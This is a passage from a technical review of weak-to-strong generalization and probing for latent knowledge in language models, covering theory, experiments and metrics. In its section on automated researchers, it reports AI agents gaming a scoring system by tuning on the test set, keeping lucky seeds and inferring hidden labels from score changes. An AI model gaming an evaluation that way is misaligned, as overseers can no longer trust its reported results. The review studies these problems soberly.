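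Li and Cai illustrate this with two worlds in which the unavoidable term is 2 and supervisors have an average risk of 5. In both, the supervisors' error has a part of size 4 in one direction and a part of size 1 in another. In the first, the student can't represent the larger part, so its risk is 2 + 1 = 3 and it beats its supervisors. In the second, the student can represent only the larger part, so its risk is 2 + 4 = 6 and it would have been better to use the supervisors' labels directly.

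Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake, since a rater with large errors the student can't learn can be more useful than a careful rater with a simple bias. One of their proofs uses a pair of supervisors like the following, with numbers added for illustration. The first has a risk of 100.01, but only 0.01 of it is error the student can represent. The second has a risk of 1.01, of which 1 is representable. The mix that gives the most accurate labels puts 99% of the weight on the second supervisor, and the student inherits an error of about 0.98. The best mix for the student puts 99% of the weight on the first, which reduces the inherited error to about 0.01.

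The formula is exact only for a student that finds the closest function in $S$. Many training methods shrink the student's outputs towards zero, and a wrong label can then cancel the shrinkage by chance. For instance, if the correct score is 1 and the student outputs half of each label it is trained on, a correct label produces 0.5, while a wrong label of 2 produces the correct score.

The theory also assumes squared loss and a linear learner that treats every supervisor's labels the same way. A linear probe on frozen activations nearly meets these assumptions, though researchers usually fit probes with a logistic loss. Fine-tuning a whole network meets them less well, because it changes the features as well as the weights on them. All the experiments in the paper use synthetic data.

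### What a flexible student learns first

A large network can represent almost any function, so with enough training it could copy every individual mistake its supervisor made. But it may learn the correct pattern first.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a result of this kind. In its artificial image data, some examples contain an easy feature, some a hard one, and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy feature, so it does no better than guessing on examples that contain only the hard one. The student is a small nonlinear network that could classify every example correctly.

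On examples that contain both features, the supervisor uses the easy one and usually gives the right label, so the student can also learn from these examples which label the hard feature predicts. With abundant data, the student can reach almost zero error on new examples while its predictions still differ from some of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rose nearly to the supervisor's.

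Early stopping works here because the correct pattern recurs across many examples, while the supervisor's wrong guesses depend on background noise that differs between examples. It is less likely to help when the labels reflect a popular misconception, because if the pretrained model already represents what people believe, it may learn the wrong pattern as easily as the right one.

### Agreement cannot reveal a common error

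It might seem that a careful analysis of the labels could at least detect a systematic error. Li and Cai prove that comparing supervisors can't reveal the error they have in common. Suppose each supervisor $j$ gives labels $g_j=f+e_j$. Choose any function $h$, and imagine a world where the truth is $f+h$ and each supervisor's error is $e_j-h$. The labels in that world are

$$(f+h)+(e_j-h)=f+e_j=g_j$$

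so they match the original labels exactly. Anything computed from the labels must also match, including every disagreement and every student trained on any mixture of them. The common error drops out of disagreements because $g_j-g_k=e_j-e_k$.

For example, three raters might give a claim scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. They are nearly right if the correct score is 0.85 and all badly wrong if it is 0.05, but their scores are equally close together in both cases.

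The same labels can make training helpful or harmful, depending on the true answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical labels but different true answers. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without some correct labels, any rule for deciding whether this training helps is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled questions.

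Some established methods estimate raters' accuracy from agreement alone. They assume that raters' errors are independent given the correct answer, which rules out a shared error. The labels can't show whether that assumption is true.

If a student could represent the truth perfectly, any part of the labels it could not fit would have to be error, so a researcher could measure how much error it had filtered out. But the part it could fit might be truth or a common error, and the researcher could not tell which from the labels.

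Label-free probes face the same obstacle, so they have to assume something about the truth that excludes most choices of $h$. Contrast-Consistent Search assumes that the truth is consistent, but this doesn't exclude the $h$ that matters most here, because popular beliefs are consistent too.

### What clean labels add

A small number of clean labels can provide the missing information. With $m$ supervisors, choosing the best mixture requires estimating at most $m-1$ quantities, however many features the student has. In Li and Cai's analysis, if labels are +1 or −1 and there are five supervisors, 400 random clean labels are enough to choose a mixture whose expected risk is within 0.01 of the best one's. Finding out whether training on a mixture helps or hurts takes many labels when the effect is small, since halving the effect quadruples the number required.

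But if every supervisor makes exactly the same error, every mixture of them makes it too. The developer can measure the error with clean labels, but cannot remove it by choosing a different supervisor. The developer has to use the clean labels to correct the student itself, or to train a student on them alone.

Training on clean labels alone works better than using the supervisors once there are enough clean labels. Li and Cai estimate this crossover for Gaussian data. Suppose the best mixture of five supervisors leaves an avoidable error of 0.05, the noise in the clean labels has variance 1, and learning the task from scratch means estimating about 200 quantities. Using the supervisors then stops being an advantage at roughly 3,900 clean labels. The calculation is idealised, but it is a good reason to include a baseline trained on clean labels alone when testing any scheme that uses them.

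Random sampling can also miss rare errors. If 1 in 1,000 questions is about a particular myth, a random set of 1,000 clean labels has a 37% chance of including none for that myth. Deliberately including questions on which popular belief is wrong requires far fewer labels than drawing them by chance.

### Asking the stronger model to improve the labels

A developer could train the stronger model on poor labels as they are, or have that model rewrite the labels first. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues prove that, in one framework, both approaches are statistically inconsistent, meaning that neither converges on the right answer as the amount of data grows.

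The framework treats a model's answers as a mixture of several hidden "concepts", or ways of answering. The strong pretrained model answers correctly within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor uses the right proportions but makes errors within each concept. The goal is to combine the strong model's answers with the supervisor's proportions.

Training on the weak labels teaches the strong model the supervisor's errors, and adding the strong model's original answers introduces that model's own wrong proportions. Somerstep and colleagues show that a blend of the two generally remains biased in a regression version of the problem.

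Refinement works differently. The developer puts some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, and the model infers which concept they illustrate and writes new answers. The new labels use concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k')$$

where $q(k'\mid x)$ is the right proportion for concept $k'$ on question $x$, and $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the chance that the model infers $k$ when the right concept is $k'$. Suppose the right concept is always "report the evidence", but the model mistakes it for "repeat the common view" 10% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels follow the common view, and relabelling more questions leaves that share unchanged.

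These refined labels could still be much better than the originals, because inconsistency only means that some error remains. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would recover the right proportions by undoing the mixing, though they consider it impractical for real tasks. The two sources together therefore contain enough information, but the usual methods fail to extract it. The framework assumes that the strong model already has a right way of answering. If its pretraining text contained only the myth, even the ideal procedure would reproduce the myth.

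### When the student can represent popular belief

Li and Cai's formula implies that a more capable student language model can represent more of the truth, which lowers the unavoidable term, but can also represent more of the supervisor's error. If the student can represent everything, its risk equals the supervisor's.

A small example shows how a useful extra feature can make the student worse. Let $t$ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $b$ be +1 for statements that most people believe and −1 for the rest. The two match on 90% of statements. The raters share the popular beliefs, so their labels always equal $b$. These labels are wrong on 10% of statements, for a mean squared error of 0.4.

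A student whose only feature is $t$ learns to output $0.8t$. This has the right sign on every statement and a squared error of 0.04, because the student can't represent where the raters go wrong. A student that also has $b$ can match every label by putting a weight of 1 on $b$ and 0 on $t$, the feature that represents the truth. Training on these labels leads it to do so, which gives it the raters' full error of 0.4.

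A model pretrained on human text probably already represents something like $b$, so a probe fitted to the same raters' labels can put weight on it too. A probe fitted to the hurried raters' verdicts can likewise put weight on how precise a citation looks, if the activations represent that.

Clean labels can shift the weight to $t$, as long as they include some myths. Without myths, a student could split its weight equally between $t$ and $b$, which would give every myth a score of zero. A random set of 200 clean labels would include about 20 statements where $t$ and $b$ differ, and fitting those labels alone would select $t$. But if the developer adds these clean labels to 10,000 labels from raters, the student gives $t$ a weight of about 0.02 and $b$ about 0.98, and it still gets every myth wrong.

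## Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

The student in the small example with true statements and popular beliefs had two features. A large language model has vastly more, and theory alone can't tell us which of its supervisor's mistakes it will copy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model that is better at the task than they are. No model was far enough ahead of people to test this directly, so they used a small model as the supervisor instead of a person.

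Each experiment uses three models. The supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune on ground truth for half of a dataset and then use to label the other half, mistakes included. The student is a large model that they fine-tune on those labels. The ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on ground truth instead. The researchers test all three on questions with known answers and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

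$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A linear probe on a newer vision network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The probe trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the probe trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels.

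A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. A probe on a smaller network had a PGR of 0.58 but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. A student with a PGR of 1 can also still repeat a myth if the large model repeats it even after training on ground truth, because the myth then lowers the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy.

### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

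Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Almost every student outperformed its supervisor, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

The language tasks were 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, converted to yes-or-no questions. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors. Larger students recovered more of the gap, and the largest often had a PGR above 0.5.

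In the chess experiments, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. The PGR was above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Fine-tuning on the weak labels made some large students worse than they were without it. Results improved when supervision went up in steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one.

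The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater preferred, as a reward model does. The PGR was only about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2. Further training on the text of the answers, without the raters' choices, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

The third task, which looks the most relevant to RLHF, uses the raters' own choices as its ground truth. A student with a PGR of 1 would therefore match a reward model trained on human labels, including its tendency to reward invented citations. The task measures how well a student can reconstruct human judgments from a poor imitation of them, not whether it could correct those judgments.

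### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from a label, including when the label is wrong. To weaken that pressure, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which replaces each label with a blend of the supervisor's opinion and the student's own:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes" on question $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

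Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes". At the start of training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student towards "no". Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's own answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It worked slightly less well than ordinary fine-tuning for small students. It also depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes". The method adjusts its rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch is rounded to "yes", which suits balanced test sets better than real questions.

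The confidence loss reinforces the student's own predictions, whether or not they are correct, so it should help with mistakes that only the supervisor makes. But if pretraining has led the student to predict confidently that shaving thickens hair, the loss would reinforce that myth even if the supervisor's labels were correct.

### Which mistakes the student copied

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time. Agreement above 70% must include some shared wrong answers. On all three tasks, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

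Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Finding that peak requires ground truth, so this result shows how much harm the extra training did but doesn't provide a way to prevent it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and experiments that too much training overfits the student to its weak supervision.

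Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. A small model's errors are apparently hard for a large model to reproduce, at least with limited data. The confidence loss further reduced how often students copied the supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

To find out how much this depends on the kind of mistake, the researchers varied the mistakes while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. They trained linear probes on a mid-sized model's activations for a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore represent every error its supervisor made, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels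 were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

They then combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a probe limited to 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the probe had without the flips. It averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as Li and Cai's formula predicts for errors a student can represent.

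In fine-tuned language models, the performance gap recovered (PGR) also varied widely depending on which labels were wrong, even when the number of wrong labels was the same. Students quickly learned the pattern of errors when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

The most worrying result came when the researchers added a sentence to each question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, and asked for the student's view. The student could then predict every label by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108) with the confidence loss.

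This is an extreme test, because a real model has to work out what raters would think rather than read it in the question. But it's also the closest any of these experiments came to the human simulator. When students could easily predict their supervisor's verdict, they gave it as their own answer, and their better knowledge of the subject made almost no difference.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

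The main experiments are evidence about latent knowledge even though they don't involve reading activations. The student sometimes answers correctly where its supervisor is systematically wrong, and the labels can't have taught it those answers directly. The student already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and mainly learned from the labels which question to answer.

Beating the supervisor isn't enough to prove this, since a student can also improve on randomly flipped labels by averaging. An experiment that did read the model's activations, on some of the language tasks, gives better evidence. A linear probe fitted to ground truth on the original large model was right 72% of the time, and fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe to ground truth, which reached 78%.

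A linear probe fitted to correct labels on the weakly trained model's activations was noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers. So the activations contained correct information that was missing from the answers. Training on faulty labels had also made this information easier for a linear probe to read. Extracting it still required ground truth, though, and a probe fitted to the weak labels did worse.

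Correct labels can also fall short if they cover only easy questions. Models trained on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions, however, often did well on harder ones. The chess result is still evidence against assuming that a company can check the easy cases carefully and rely on generalization for the hard ones.

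### Small models don't make human mistakes

Burns and colleagues list two main ways their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results too optimistic.

These experiments differ in two ways from people supervising future models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, but the students never had to predict small models during pretraining, which may be why they copied small-model errors so poorly. Second, the pretraining text already included human writing about many of the test questions or similar ones, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this second difference, because its students were newer vision networks that had seen no image labels during pretraining, and they still improved on AlexNet.

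The first difference matters more for hurried raters. A small model usually mislabels a science question because it can't work out the answer. Hurried raters mislabel answers because they prefer precise citations, and a model trained on human writing may represent that preference very well. If so, the experiment with the supervisor's opinion written into the question is a better guide than the average PGR on language tasks.

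The design is even less suited to testing errors that the weak and strong models share. All the models had the same pretraining dataset, and PGR measures only the gap between a small model and a large one. A myth that both models still believe after training on ground truth isn't part of that gap. The paper suggests checking the results with third-grade children as supervisors, which would at least introduce human mistakes. It also leaves out the reinforcement learning step, so no policy was trained that could find and exploit the student's remaining errors.

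### Newer models, and how much the labels add

Reported recovery is often much higher in later experiments with open models, partly because some students are already good before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained students on labels from much smaller models for five sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured recovery from the untrained student's accuracy rather than the supervisor's, which shows what share of the benefit of correct labels the weak labels provide. The table gives the paper's accuracies for ordinary training on randomly chosen weak labels, and the PGR calculated from them.

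| Student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained on weak labels | Trained on ground truth | PGR | Share of training benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 87% |

The two OLMo students have almost the same PGR, but the weak labels helped the larger one very little, since it would have had a PGR of 0.81 with no training. For a strong modern student, a high PGR can mean only that training on a few weak labels didn't make it much worse. The Qwen result is better evidence of learning from a weak supervisor, because training on labels from a far less accurate model gave Qwen most of the improvement that ground truth would have. Uzunoğlu and colleagues got better results with all three students by filtering the labels using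 the supervisor's hidden states.

Other tasks remain difficult. Somerstep and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions. In *DC-W2S*, by Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), the task was to judge each step of an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. Experts can't label enough steps, so the labels came from language models acting as judges and from checks on how often a model reached the right conclusion when it continued the argument from a given step. They warn that a student trained on all these labels may simply learn the automated judges' systematic errors.

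Its solution is to treat labels differently depending on whether the judges agree, both on the step itself and on similar steps. This should remove many errors specific to individual judges. A label that all the judges get wrong would still count as reliable, unless the known final answer exposed the mistake.

Researchers can study systematic error more cleanly by building a misleading pattern into the data. In an image set called Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) used this and two other biased image sets, with ten supervisor-student pairs. Its analysis separates the share of exceptions, such as water birds on land, in the supervisor's training data from their share in the images the supervisor labels for the student. The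 same separation makes sense for human raters, because a company can improve what its raters know or send them more questions on which popular belief is wrong.

### When the alternative is human labels

Most of these experiments compare the weak labels with ground truth. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also compares them with human labels, using people's preferences between answers on four online forums. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 30% of the human-labelled data and had it label the rest. They trained models 14 and 28 times its size on either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

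A separate preference model compared the students' answers with a baseline's. On average, students trained on human labels won 53.9% of comparisons, those trained on the small model's labels won 55.8%, and those trained with a version designed to make better use of the small model's confidence won 56.6%. That last version outperformed human labels in all eight combinations of forum and student size.

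The small model learned about these preferences only from human labels, so it probably averaged out people's slips but kept any bias common to most of the forum's users. The judge was also a model of human preferences, so it might well share that bias and reward it. The result is good evidence that a weak model can filter out individual raters' errors, but it provides little evidence about whether the students became more truthful.

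### What automated researchers achieved

AI agents have also searched for better training methods, and they scored much higher than people did on the same task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The two people reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

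One of the agents' methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.78, uses the student's latent knowledge to correct the supervisor's labels. It starts with the untrained student's logit margin, the difference between the scores the model gives to two possible answers, and uses it to calculate how likely each answer is to be the better one. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on questions of that type and combines this error rate with the student's probabilities using Bayes' rule.

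For example, suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is, the probability of A falls only slightly:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73$$

With a supervisor that is right 95% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 17%, and the corrected label would be B. The method therefore overrules the supervisor where the supervisor seems unreliable, but it estimates that reliability from the student's own predictions, without ground truth. If A is a myth and both the student and the supervisor choose it, the supervisor's label raises the probability of A from 80% to 86%.

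One method, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.93, fitted a Contrast Consistent Search probe to the student's hidden states and gave more weight to examples where the probe agreed with the supervisor's label. This is equally poor protection against errors that the probe and the supervisor share, because those examples also get more weight.

The 0.97 is best treated as an upper estimate, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring system and so were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. They also used tricks that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best. Others changed a single prediction and worked out the hidden label from whether the score went up.

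They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, where the untrained student's own answers were much worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried the logit-margin method on Anthropic's much larger Sonnet 4.0, using the company's production training system and a dataset about which answers are more helpful. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's margins were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the margins poorly, because the model had to choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

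## Measurements of internal readings against stated answers

Researchers can measure a language model's verdict on a question from the answer it writes, from the scores it gives the possible answers just before writing one (such as the logit margin between "yes" and "no"), or from a probe fitted to its activations. If the probe is right more often than the written answer, the model has information that its answer doesn't express. But a developer needs an internal-representation reward only if the scores also lack that information. When researchers added the scores to the comparison, much of the probes' apparent advantage disappeared.

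### Probing without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast Consistent Search in 2022. They turned each yes-or-no question into a statement ending with "Yes" and one ending with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the last word, so they removed it by subtracting each set's average from every activation in that set. They then fitted a linear probe to the unlabelled questions by minimising a loss that is low when the probabilities for the two statements are confident and sum to one.

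For a new question, the probe averages the probability of the "Yes" statement and one minus the probability of the "No" statement, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't establish which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test set and reported the better score.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time, against 62.8% for the models' direct answers. Moving each model's threshold so that half its answers were "yes" raised the accuracy of the direct answers to 67.2%, which removed just over half of the probe's 8.4-point advantage. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the label-free probe missed a lot of information in the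 activations.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. Most models were hardly affected. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% even with the adjusted threshold, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also found that *correctly* answered questions in the same position had a similar effect. The drop may therefore have come from the unusual prompt, rather than from the model imitating the wrong answers while still representing the right ones.

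The misleading prompt reduced the probe's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5% when the probe used the part of UnifiedQA that produces the answer, but not when it used the part that processes the question. This is decent evidence that later layers can lose information that earlier layers contain.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the probe may then pick up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

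### Shifting activations towards true answers

Even an accurate probe may detect something that has no influence on what the model writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested for this influence by changing the activations. They used LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. With 5,918 answers labelled true or false, they fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

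Li and colleagues report a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, but the two figures measure different tasks. The probe classifies supplied answers as true or false, while the model has to write its own. Because false answers outnumber true ones, a probe that rejected every answer would be right about 56% of the time, and the model has no comparable baseline.

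The intervention gives better evidence. While the model writes, it adds a fixed vector to the output $x$ of each of the most accurate heads at every token:

$$x \;\to\; x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The researchers measured truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model can't score well by refusing to answer. The score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The original LLaMA's score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting its activations along a random direction gave 31.2%, and using the direction from Contrast Consistent Search gave 33.4%. The direction found with labels therefore influences the answers.

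When both methods could use only 5% of the questions, the simpler method of putting worked examples in LLaMA's prompt scored 49.5%, against 43.5% for the intervention. Combining them scored 51.4%. Strengthening the intervention made the model reply "I have no comment" more often.

### Why probes and answers disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes and answers question by question, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. It distinguished three patterns. In "confabulation", the model's answer is confidently wrong while the probe is uncertain. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others. In "deception", a term the paper uses without implying intent, the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

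"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. Direct answers there were right about half the time, which would also happen if a model gave nearly every claim the same verdict and about half the claims were true. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might substantially change the result.

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a 70% chance of being correct, it was correct about 70% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were often much too confident. But the probes also missed some useful information in the models' output. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, which could not have happened if the probe had already captured all of that information.

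The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers too. Its answers then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the third dataset. Someone who already has clean labels may get better results by fine-tuning the model on them than by fitting a probe.

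### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter test of whether a model has knowledge it doesn't express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose a question $q$ has a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and some method gives each answer a score $S$. The model's knowledge according to that score is

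$$K_S(q)=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,w) \text{ with } S(q,a)>S(q,w)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

where $a$ is a correct answer and $w$ a wrong one. This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some score based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers compared a linear probe with three output scores. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model would output "True" when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

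They used about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, who made a product and which label released a record. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model check them against the known answer. On 64% of questions the known answer never appeared, so they added it to the sampled answers.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave the candidates these scores:

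| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct candidates and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

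Across three models and four kinds of fact, the probe's average $K$ was always higher than that of the best output score. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a $K$ of 0.70 compared with 0.50, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, and Llama's gap was so small because of it. The gap for Llama would have been far larger if the researchers had looked only at the probability of writing each answer.

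The practical benefit was small relative to the gap. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. The gain was limited mainly because the correct answer often wasn't among the samples. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the known answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

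Those questions are a problem for any reward, whether it comes from a rater or a probe, because training can reinforce only the answers a policy produces. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can turn a rare correct answer into the model's usual one without teaching it new facts, provided that the correct answer occasionally turns up.

Letting the model think first may be more useful in such cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 13 models and estimated that the strongest had stored over 95% of the facts in a test set drawn from Wikipedia. Their errors were mostly failures to recall facts, especially facts that were rare or asked about in reverse, and thinking before answering helped.

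### The model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, reduced the gap between a model's knowledge and its predictions on several benchmarks by realigning the part of the activations that encodes the correct answer with the part that determines the prediction. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much of the gap requires access to the activations.

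In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was asked whether a possible conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid. The other 600 each contained one change that made them invalid, usually a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures missing from the probe's training data.

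Villuri and colleagues then measured the logit margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers "yes" when the margin is above zero. Without any training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, meaning that valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would always answer "yes". The scores already contained most of the information that the probe found, but a threshold of zero was too low to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

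For example, a valid conclusion might have a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one a margin of 2.2. The model answers "yes" to both, but a threshold of 2.9 would make both answers correct. The researchers fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4%, mainly because they moved the margins back to around zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, it reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

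The probe's advantage was much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between "yes" and "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUROC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

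The largest model's accuracy fell to 84.8% when it could write freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Comparing the probe only with its freely written replies would again have made the model seem to have a lot of hidden knowledge.

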